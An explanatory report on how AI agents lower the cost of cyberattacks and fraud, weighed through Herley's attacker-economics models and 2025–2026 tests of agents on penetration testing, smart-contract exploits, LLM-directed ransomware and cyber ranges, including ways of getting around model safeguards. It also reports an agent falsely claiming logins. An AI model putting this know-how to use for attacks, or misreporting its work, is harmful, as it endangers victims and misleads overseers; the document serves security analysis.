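# How cheap AI attackers change security that relies on attacks and insider misconduct being costly

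## How does security depend on attacks being expensive?

Organisations lose money, data and control to both outsiders and their own people. An *outside attack* is an attempt by someone without authorised access to an organisation to harm or rob it, such as a burglary, a forged invoice or a break-in over the internet. *Insider misconduct* is fraud, theft, sabotage or abuse of power by someone whom the organisation has given access, such as a cashier or a system administrator. Locks, passwords, audits and criminal law protect against both. Few of these would stop someone with unlimited time, skill and nerve, but they are usually enough because wrongdoing takes work, often needs accomplices and carries some risk of prison, and the proceeds are seldom worth the effort and risk.

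An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system, to carry out a multi-step task. *Delegation* is giving a person or an AI agent a task to do on one's behalf. People delegated wrongdoing long before computers, but a human accomplice wants a share and may talk. Software that does part of the work cheaply can reduce the need for accomplices. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) says that complex attacks have so far been confined to well-resourced groups because of the time, expertise, tools and infrastructure they require, and warns that AI could lower these barriers. How much that matters to an institution depends on how its safeguards work, particularly whether they rely on being expensive, slow or difficult to get past.

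### Three ways a safeguard can work

Some safeguards make an act impossible. A thief can't steal records that a company never kept, and a clerk can't empty an account that the clerk's login can't access. Other safeguards leave the act possible but require time, money or skill to carry it out. Still others leave the act easy but make punishment likely, as a camera above a cash machine does.

Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* explains everyday security in terms of value, locks and punishment. A wrongdoer weighs the value of the loot against the risk of punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Locks only make break-ins hard enough to keep out casual intruders. A bank's safe-deposit box, with its steel, time locks and multiple keys, gives nearly perfect protection, but it is so expensive and inconvenient that people use it only for things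 they seldom need and could hardly replace. They accept a small chance of loss for everything else.

Security questions protect accounts by making attacks laborious. The answer to "What was the name of your first school?" is not secret, since old classmates know it and a patient stranger can find it. That search might take an hour for one victim, but it would take a hundred thousand hours for a hundred thousand victims, and most of those accounts will hold nothing worth stealing. A bicycle lock is similar, since the right cutter opens it. So is a bank's rule that new customers must appear at a branch with identity papers. A criminal can forge the papers, but each forgery takes effort and money. Safeguards of this sort are usually called *friction*.

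Many safeguards work in more than one way. Having to go to the branch adds friction for a forger and also puts the forger's face on camera. Cheaper labour affects the mechanisms differently. It directly reduces friction, but it doesn't make impossible acts possible and need not change the risk of arrest. Lampson thought that security in the physical world depends more on police than on locks. But police are a weak deterrent against strangers on the internet, so much of online security has had to rely on friction.

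### The older view: block every attack

Computer security has traditionally used a stricter standard. In its usual thought experiment, one defender, Alice, faces one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until something works. Mallory needs only one hole, so Alice must close them all, and her security is only as good as its weakest link. The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote that "a secure system must defend against all possible attacks", including those the defender does not know about.

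In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley quotes that line and tries to apply it to the two billion people who were using the internet when he wrote. He supposes that there are two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers at the time. Users would still outnumber attackers a thousand to one, so most users could not have a persistent Mallory of their own. The strict standard also doesn't help set priorities. If anything short of complete defence counts as failure, every partial measure is worthless, and nobody can say whether software that records keystrokes is a bigger threat than a stranger reading the screen over someone's shoulder.

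Experience does not fit the strict standard either. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most people who neglect security come to no harm. They cite a survey in which 90% of respondents used the same password for several accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users a year had an account hijacked. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, the careless majority would suffer break-ins regularly.

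### The profit condition

Herley's answer starts from an attacker who wants money. Such a person has to choose a target, get in, and then turn the access into cash. Write G for the gain from an attack and C for its cost. The business can last only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the expected gain: the average over every attack, including the ones that fail. C has to include everything too, from finding victims to getting the money out.

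The condition is hard to meet because the gains from a few successes must cover the cost of every attempt. Suppose a fraudster spends $20 of effort on each target and takes $1,000 from one target in a hundred. The average gain is $10 per target, so the fraudster loses an average of $10 per target. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* gives the general rule for an attacker who goes after everybody: the share of worthwhile targets must exceed C/(G + C), with G now standing for the net gain from a success. If that share is 1%, a success must net more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. The fraudster therefore breaks even when an attempt costs $10 and a success nets $990. A fall in cost from $20 to $15 would still leave the attack unprofitable, but a further fall to $9 would make it worthwhile to attack everyone.

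If attacks cost nothing, or if the prize were infinite, the condition would rule out no attacks, and Alice would again have to block them all. Herley argues that online attacks are not free, though many people talk as if they were. If any attack were free, criminals would run it against every target all the time, and spam would swamp all other traffic. Scripts take work to set up and need infrastructure. A script that finds dozens of victims today won't necessarily find dozens more tomorrow. Getting money out is also generally hard, even where getting in is cheap. Herley concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort".

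The spam argument shows only that cost is above zero, not that it is the main thing limiting attacks. Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what C includes. Herley counts finding victims and laundering the proceeds as well as the break-in, and under that broad definition the claim is plausible. But a tool that makes only the break-in cheaper would then leave the other costs in place to limit attacks.

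### Scalable and targeted attacks

Attack costs differ most in how they grow with the number of targets. In a *scalable attack*, the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets. Examples include viruses, worms and bulk phishing (fake messages that lure people into giving up their passwords). In a *targeted attack*, each target needs separate effort, so the cost grows in step with the number of targets. The *marginal cost*, which is the cost of attacking one more target, is close to zero for a scalable attack and substantial for a targeted one.

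A scalable attack reaches millions of people, so defenders also see it and rival criminals copy it. It is also poorly suited to small groups of targets, because its cost does not fall in proportion to its reach. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* notes that a spammer might reach 350 million people for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1. Fixed costs have the same effect on attacks that use software flaws. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of such an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building a way to use it. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to build than one on a program with 10 million, but far more than a thousandth as much, so criminals concentrate on popular software.

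Most kinds of attack are not scalable. Attacks that need physical proximity don't scale, and neither do attacks that need knowledge of the victim, such as a carefully researched email to one employee, a password guess based on a favourite team, or an answer to the security question about a first school. Herley also counts the "stuck in London" scam as non-scalable, in which a criminal takes over someone's account and begs the person's friends for emergency cash, because each friend needs a conversation. The Nigerian advance-fee fraud is a hybrid that opens with bulk email and then turns into weeks of individual manipulation.

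A targeted attacker reaches few victims and so needs a large gain from each. Herley argues in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that this works only where value is both visible and concentrated in few hands, which leads the attacker to ignore the great majority of people. Most users therefore never face most attacks. For example, an ordinary person with weak answers to security questions is safe from an attack that would exploit them, because it would cost more than it would bring in.

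Herley classes an attack as non-scalable if it needs human labour because nobody can fully automate it, so the boundary between scalable and non-scalable attacks can move as automation improves. When Herley wrote, researching a stranger and writing them a persuasive letter took a person's time. An AI agent that does both makes the attack somewhat more scalable.

### Finding someone worth robbing

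A *viable target* is one that would both succumb to an attack and yield more than the attack costs. Attackers can't see from outside which targets are viable, and wealth is a poor guide. Herley notes that anyone can look up the hundred richest people in the world, but attacking them won't reliably make money. The attacker has to guess from observable traits, such as an address, an employer or an occupation, and every wrong guess wastes effort.

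This is the same problem that doctors face when they screen for a rare disease. Let d be the share of viable targets in the population. By Bayes's theorem, when d is small,

P(viable | signs) ≈ d × P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable)

The rarer viable targets are, the less a given sign of viability helps an attacker find them. If a fraction d of potential targets are viable and the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed, the signs must be about T/d times more common among viable targets than among the rest.

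In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, so T/d is 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500. Among a million people, 100 would be viable. If half of those 100 show some sign, attacking everyone with the sign brings 50 successes, so the attacker can make at most 1,000 attempts. At most 950 of the 999,900 people who aren't viable can therefore show the sign, or about one in 1,050. The sign must be about 526 times as common among viable people as among the rest; Herley's formula gives 500 because it drops some small terms. Mammograms, which draw on decades of work on millions of cases, have a ratio of only 14.5, based on figures Herley cites that they flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients.

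A second example of Herley's needs correcting. He writes that signs that give a 90% chance of viability when one person in 100 is viable would give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. He gets this by dividing 90% by 1,000, but the approximation above holds only while the probability it yields is small, and 90% is not small. To give a 90% chance at the higher density, the signs must be 891 times as common among viable targets as among others. At the lower density, the same signs give a chance of about 0.9%, or one in 113, which is still small but about ten times Herley's figure.

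An attacker with mediocre signs of which targets are viable can still go after just the likeliest ones, but will then miss most viable targets. In the Nigerian-scam paper, Herley considers an attacker whose scoring ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacking the top 1% of targets by score would be unprofitable, the profit-maximising attacker reaches only about 5% of viable targets. If attacking the top 0.1% would also be unprofitable, the attacker reaches only 0.19%. Better signs are hard to get, because learning which signs work takes a large collection of past victims, which an attacker without good signs cannot collect.

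Herley uses the same reasoning to explain why the Nigerian scammers tell such a ridiculous story. Sending bulk email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes many hours. A ridiculous story drives away all but the most gullible, so the scammer spends those hours on people likely to pay. The explanation is ingenious, but Herley derived it from the model and did not test different emails on different recipients.

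AI could help an attacker here by improving the selection of targets or by making selection less necessary. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that early automated attacks could do little to differentiate among targets, whereas capable agents might make finer decisions about whom to engage, which could even reduce the number of attacks. Selection becomes less necessary if each attempt costs less. At a tenth of the cost, one success in 200 attempts may be enough, rather than one in 20, and the required ratio in Herley's example falls from 500 to 50.

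### Getting the money out

*Monetisation*, turning access into money that the attacker can keep, has been the hardest step in bank fraud. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue this from the protection that customers have against fraud. American rules limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the whole loss. If anyone with a password could send money out of an account irreversibly and without trace, every customer could move their own money to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not survive that, so such transfers must be difficult. Transfers that need only a password are in fact reversible, and the irreversible kinds (cash, a Western Union payment) require a card and PIN, or a signature and identification in person.

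Thieves get around this with a *money mule*, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on, often believing the job is real. The thief transfers $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief the other $8,100 by a wire transfer that nobody can reverse. Then the bank discovers the fraud and reverses the first transfer.

| | Before discovery | After discovery |
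|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has really robbed the mule, or a bank if the mule cannot pay. A mule can make only one or two transfers before payments start to bounce, and recruiting another takes persuasion. Stolen passwords were far more plentiful. Researchers watching a single network of infected computers counted 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days. At that rate, using them all would require about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco, the network equipment company, put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity at up to 10,000 to one.

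Sellers also offered credentials with a face value of $10 million for $500, which suggests that buyers could not simply withdraw the money. Florêncio and Herley themselves warn against relying on such figures, because they are asking prices in anonymous forums full of cheats, and nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. Reversed transfers are stronger evidence. In five thefts from small organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs reported, the banks blocked or recovered between about two thirds and all of the money. In the largest, they got back $1.8 million of $2 million.

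The authors limit these claims to password theft from American consumers around 2011. The protection exists because payments can be reversed, so it is weaker when a payment is final or the victim makes it willingly. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, doesn't require the victim's bank password. Herley mentioned it in one sentence, as a possible strategy that works best against people without good backups, but in 2025 *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* called it a popular choice among malicious actors.

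### Safety in a crowd

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* explains why scalable attacks also leave so many careless people alone, which targeting costs do not explain. Someone attacking a crowd earns the average return across everyone in it, so careful people's precautions make the whole campaign less profitable. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-efforts defence, as opposed to a weakest-link one. If enough people take precautions, the attack becomes unprofitable and nobody runs it, which also protects the people who took none.

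Their worked example is an attack on people who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose that 1% of users protect their bank account this way, and that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. Others will also think of an attack this simple. If 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same accounts and on average each gets a hundredth of the money. With $100 in each account, an attacker's expected gain is a millionth of a dollar per person tried. The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three traits are independent, which they may well not be (people who post about their dogs probably post other things too). Even if the result is too low by a factor of a hundred, the expected gain is only a hundredth of a cent per person.

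Variety in people's security habits therefore protects them as much as strong habits do. A bad habit is dangerous when many people share it, because attacking it is then profitable. It also follows that a bank's fraud detection may protect customers more than anything they do themselves, because it reduces the return on every kind of attack.

Much of this rests on a model and the observation that disaster has not struck. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) provides a more direct test, using some two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec detected on its customers' machines. If a new exploit (a working method of using a software flaw) is expensive to build, mass attackers should keep using old ones for as long as those work. The study found that they did. In about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same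 exploit. Attackers also mostly used one exploit per version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to use. The one clear exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two different flaws in the same version. The published code for the second was a rearrangement of the code for the first, so the new exploit took almost no work to build.

The regression accounts for only a little over a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The data do not identify individual attackers, and the authors concede that a shortage of skilled exploit writers, or trouble finding suppliers, could produce a similar pattern. For this report's purposes, those explanations are close to the cost explanation, since scarce skill and hard-to-find suppliers are also costs to attackers.

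### Where each view applies

Herley's account fits attackers who want money, do not care whom they get it from, and face a large population. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attacks motivated by revenge, jealousy, curiosity or the wish for fame, cases where attacker and victim know each other, and the long, well-funded intrusions that the industry calls advanced persistent threats. They are also writing about private individuals, not companies. An attacker may well profit from targeting a single firm that holds large sums in one place, and in that respect the firm is more like Alice than like one user among many.

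*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the magazine version of Herley's article, advises defenders who are each one of many potential targets to guard against all scalable attacks, and to neglect attacks whose viable targets are rare, hard to recognise and hard to turn into money. Herley's example is reading screens over people's shoulders. If one screen in 100,000 is viable, an attacker who needs one success in 20 would have to find signs that are 5,000 times more common among viable screens. *The Iterated Weakest Link* models a defender who faces many threats and does not know which will materialise. It finds that even with a single valuable asset to protect, letting some attacks succeed can be more rational than trying to block everything in advance.

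Spies and saboteurs don't need to turn an attack into money, which is the step that stops most bank fraud. They also start with a target in mind, so they don't have to search for one. Lampson noted that in national security the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker. Because neither the need to make money nor the threat of punishment holds these attackers back, the weakest-link view is close to right, and the only adequate safeguards are those that make an attack impossible or so hard that even a state gives up.

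A large institution usually faces both kinds of attacker and cannot tell in advance which is coming. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers this problem for infrastructure shared by many AI agents in finance. A profit-seeker will mostly leave such well-defended infrastructure alone and attack softer targets, while a state preparing to cause disruption is nearly indifferent to the expense. High costs therefore reduce ordinary attacks but not the rare catastrophic ones, which anyone responsible for a financial system's stability has to plan for. But even an intelligence service has a limited number of skilled people, so if each operation takes less of their time, the service can presumably run more operations.

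## How far have AI agents cut the cost of an outside attack?

Since 2025, researchers have reported the cost of attacks that AI agents carried out in laboratories and on test networks. The figures range from less than a cent for one step of an intrusion to more than $1,700 for finding and exploiting a new flaw in a cryptocurrency program. Almost all of them are charges for using a model. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and an agent that works for hours can use millions. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that a million tokens of output cost $60 from OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 and $8 from the newer o3 five months later.

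Tokens are only part of the cost in Herley's profit condition, which also includes the cost of finding victims, failed attempts and getting the money out. An attack with a low token bill may also still require skill. An agent that needs an expert to set it up and steer it saves money for people who could already attack, while one that anyone can run also increases the number of potential attackers. The 2025 tests mostly measured price, and the best evidence on skill came in 2026.

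### Single steps for a few dollars

*LLMs as Hackers* (2023) tests whether a model can use an ordinary user's account on a Linux computer to gain full control of the machine, one step in a longer intrusion. At July 2025 prices, some setups cost 0.5 to 43 cents per success, but the paper recommends more work to make them effective. The two runs it calls promising both used GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and cost $1.54 and $11.43 per success.

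*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a longer part of an attack. It describes a prototype in which a language model directs the ransomware. Once the program is on a victim's machine, the model surveys the files, identifies the important ones, locks, copies or destroys them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. The paper puts a complete run at about 23,000 tokens and $0.70, or about $30 per million tokens. At o3's output price, the same run would cost about 18 cents. The team used open models, which anyone can download and run, because commercial providers block such requests and may suspend the account.

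The 70 cents covers only part of the crime. Raz and colleagues start with a machine that the attacker has already infected and leave out the negotiation and the payment, so their prototype replaces only the person who carries out the steps in between.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* comes closer to measuring the cost of breaking in. The two security companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on one from a real incident, and had an experienced tester confirm that each was solvable. They then had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack the sites. The agents solved nine of the ten. Counting failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

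Failed runs raised the cost of the three more expensive challenges, which the agents solved in only 30% to 60% of runs. At about $2 a run, each success cost between $3 and $7. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, and Wiz Research and Irregular think that so few repeats would be unlikely to raise an alarm.

For eight of the ten challenges, the companies also list the bounty for reporting the original flaw, which ranges from $2,000 to $27,500. These bounties are a thousand or more times the agents' dollar or two, but that ratio doesn't measure how far the cost has fallen, because the two sums pay for different work. A bounty hunter has to find a flaw that may not be there, while the agents knew that each site had one and got a clear signal when they found it. The companies report that without such a signal, agents exaggerate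 minor findings and struggle to tell real access from noise.

In a second test, the agents had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges and decide where to look. They solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still under $10. But every challenge site in the domain had a flaw. On the open internet, an agent would spend much of its budget on sites where it finds nothing.

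The companies also had an agent investigate how a real intruder had got into a customer's system. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour but stayed within the few leads it had been given and found nothing. A human investigator started again with a wider search and found the entry point in about five minutes.

### Paying for the misses

With smart contracts, researchers can also put a price on the search for flaws. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency according to fixed rules, so a flaw in one can let a stranger take the money directly. In a project with the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and tested ten models on them in simulation. Between them, the models produced working exploits for 207 contracts, worth $550.1 million. The researchers point out that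 this total does not show whether attacks would be profitable, because they had picked contracts they knew were vulnerable.

So on 3 October 2025 they ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. For GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models, the sums are:

$3,476 total cost ÷ 2,849 contracts = $1.22 per contract

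$3,476 total cost ÷ 2 flaws = $1,738 per flaw

$3,694 total revenue ÷ 2 flaws = $1,847 per flaw

$1,847 − $1,738 = $109 profit per flaw

By Herley's rule for attacking everybody, an attacker who spends $1.22 on each target and takes an average of $1,847 from each success breaks even at one success in every 1,514 contracts. GPT-5 succeeded on one in 1,425. That very small profit depended on two finds, worth about $2,500 and $1,200, and missing either would have meant a loss. The profit would have been much larger in June, when the first flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 because more money was available to take.

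Four days after the agent's discovery, an attacker used the second flaw to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the funds at risk from the first flaw and returned them to their owners. The agent had no rivals in the simulation, but a thief on the live blockchain would have to reach the money before anyone else did.

The price also depends on targets being easy to choose. The blockchain had gained 9.4 million contracts in the previous six months, and scanning all of them at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. The researchers narrowed the field to 2,849 with simple filters based on public information, such as whether anyone had traded the token lately and whether its market had at least $1,000 available. Few other kinds of crime would let attackers choose targets this easily, because, as Herley argued, most attackers can't see from outside which targets are worth the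 trouble. The proceeds also arrive as cryptocurrency, with no bank to reverse the payment. The thief still has to spend the coins without being identified, and the $109 doesn't account for that or for the risk of arrest.

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall, partly because newer models need fewer tokens. Across four generations of Claude, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% (a chart caption in the same write-up gives 65.8%). A fall in cost matters a lot to an attack that is close to breaking even. If the bill for the whole scan fell by 70%, for example, the profit per flaw would rise from $109 to more than $1,300. This is only an illustration, because the token counts cover successful exploits, and most of the bill went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

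### Agents against professionals

None of these tests had people doing the same work at a known wage. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared several AI agents with ten penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The testers and agents worked on the same live network, a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to subordinate agents and checks their results.

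The version of ARTEMIS that placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, used models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The paper's figure of $18 an hour is for a different version, which ran on GPT-5 alone and placed seventh, ahead of five professionals. Only 55% of the $18 version's findings were valid, compared with 82% for the $59 version, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. ARTEMIS sometimes reported that it had logged in when the site had sent it back to the login page.

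Cost per valid finding is a fairer comparison. Over ten hours, the cheap version made six valid findings at about $30 each, and the more expensive version made nine at about $66 each. The professionals averaged about seven, or $87 per finding at $60 an hour. By this rough measure, which ignores how serious each flaw was, the agents cut the cost by between a quarter and two thirds. This saving is useful but much smaller than the thousandfold fall that seemed to follow from the bounties.

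The human rate is also only an average American salary divided by working hours. A company that hires outside testers will pay more, and a criminal may have cheaper labour. The agents' cost leaves out pay for the researcher who watched every session, though an attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage could skip the supervision. All participants started with a student's login. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

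The 2025 prices therefore cover different parts of an attack:

| Test | Price | Failed attempts included? | Search for targets included? | Monetisation included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz and colleagues | About $0.70 per run | No | No, the machine is already infected | No |
| Wiz Research and Irregular | Under $10 per success | Yes | Only in the second test, among flawed sites | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | $1,738 per flaw | Yes | Yes, after free filtering | Partly, up to holding cryptocurrency |
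| Lin and colleagues | $18 or $59 per hour | Yes | Only within one assigned network | No |

None of these figures includes the cost of building the agent or the risk of prison. How much these omissions matter depends on how much of the total cost the agent takes over. The fraudster from the profit condition spends $20 on each target and has to get below $10. If the break-in costs $8 of that $20, an agent that does it for free still leaves $12, and the fraud loses money. If the break-in costs $15, the same agent leaves only $5, and the fraud is profitable.

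### Can a novice do it?

Specialists built and ran the agents in all of these tests, so we can't infer from the prices what a beginner could do. Early in 2026, the evidence suggested that AI mainly helped people who were already skilled. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less-skilled teams got weaker results. This is weak evidence, because the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

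*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a reason. Many participants had meant to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks once the timed competition began. Experts gave it precise technical instructions and did better than novices, whose poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks.

Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, show how quickly this may be changing. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave people a set of hacking challenges and the best chatbots of August 2025 to help them. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Even with eight hours, both novices and technically trained participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

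In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

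The second study used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, which carries out the steps itself instead of advising a person who must carry them out. The comparison doesn't show which change mattered more, but an attacker gets both. A bigger weakness is that no novices took part in the second study. The researchers wrote the prompts they thought a novice would write, and a real beginner might give up sooner or fail to notice that the agent was stuck. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money, so the $20 total may be a little low for someone starting afresh.

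Even so, the result suggests that attackers won't keep needing much skill. Good instructions probably matter most when a task is slightly too hard for the agent to finish alone. When the agent can finish alone, a plain request is enough. If so, the competitions and the RAND tests don't really conflict, and fewer kinds of attack will need an expert as models improve. But the RAND challenges were built to be solved, had nobody defending them, and came with the target already chosen. A novice criminal would have to choose a target without the test designers' help.

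### Whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses larger tests called *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that an agent has to work through from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned wiki page, puts the cost of an Opus 4.6 attempt at about £65 and says a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack.

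According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. Newer models have since beaten the February trend. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took ten minutes and 22 seconds to do a task that the institute thought might take an expert 12 hours. The expert's time would cost $720 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used.

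Progress has been less even on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to which challenges an agent can solve.

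The most demanding network test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

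GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its median time 15.4 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. Dividing cost by time gives between $10 and $11 an hour for both models, so the newer one was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner. It also succeeded every time, so its cost per success on this network includes no failed runs.

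$168 would buy less than three hours of a penetration tester's time at $60 an hour. Probably no one could break into a hardened network in three hours, but the institute has not published a human attempt on Zero Energy, so we can't say how far the cost has fallen. Some press coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months the institute spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it.

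Several things made the attack cheaper than a real one would be. The range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, so the $168 leaves out some or all of the cost of getting in. But the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do.

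The institute also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do for a hacker. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards, obtain the kind of access OpenAI reserves for approved security users, or use an open model that has no such limits. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute does not assume that open models will match the closed models' more recent jumps as quickly. A criminal without special access may therefore have to wait some months before being able to carry out a Zero Energy attack.

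The institute plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. This should give the first estimate of the cost of breaking in, separate from the cost of the rest of the attack.

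## Which targets become worth attacking when the cost falls?

An attacker breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. If an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable, so this attacker would have to find signs that are about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

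If every cost falls a hundredfold, an attempt costs 50 cents and one success in 2,000 is enough. The signs then need to be only five times as common among viable targets:

(1/2,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 5

A screening test as good as a mammogram, which has a ratio of 14.5, would have been useless to this attacker before the cost fell, but is now better than the attacker needs. If the cost falls 500-fold, to 10 cents, the required ratio drops to 1. The attacker can then break even by attacking everyone, and will profit from doing so if the cost falls any further.

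As the cost of an attempt falls, attempts grow much faster than successes. In Herley's population of a million, 50 successes would pay for 1,000 attempts at $50 each or 100,000 at 50 cents each. At 10 cents each, the attacker can try all million people and succeed against all 100 viable targets, which is a thousand times as many attempts as at $50 but only twice as many successes.

But cheaper attacks also make more targets viable, since a target has to yield more than the attack costs. An attack that is certain to take $20 from someone loses money if it costs $50 but makes money if it costs 50 cents. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would lose $20. Including them raises the average gain from attacking everyone only from 10 cents to 12, but there are 1,000 of them in the million, against 100 of the richer victims. Most of the new victims would therefore be people or firms that no one had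 bothered to rob before, and they would contribute little to the attacker's income.

### If some costs do not fall

All this assumes that everything gets cheaper, including the risk of prison. Suppose instead that each attempt carries a one-in-10,000 chance of arrest, and that the attacker would pay $50,000 to avoid being arrested. The risk is then worth $5 per attempt, a tenth of the original $50. If only the other $45 falls, the attacker still has to choose targets carefully:

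| What gets cheaper | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed | How many times as common the signs must be among viable targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| Everything, a hundredfold | $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Everything, 500-fold | $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 (no signs needed) |
| Everything but the risk of arrest, a hundredfold | $5.45 | 1 in 183 | 55 |
| Everything but the risk of arrest, to nothing | $5 | 1 in 200 | 50 |

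Monetisation affects an attack's profitability differently from upfront costs, because the attacker mostly pays for it after a success. A money mule's commission only reduces the gain from each theft. But if a thief can find only enough mules to cash out 50 thefts, the 51st is worth nothing, however little it cost. Cheap attacks therefore favour crimes in which the victim pays the attacker directly, such as ransomware.

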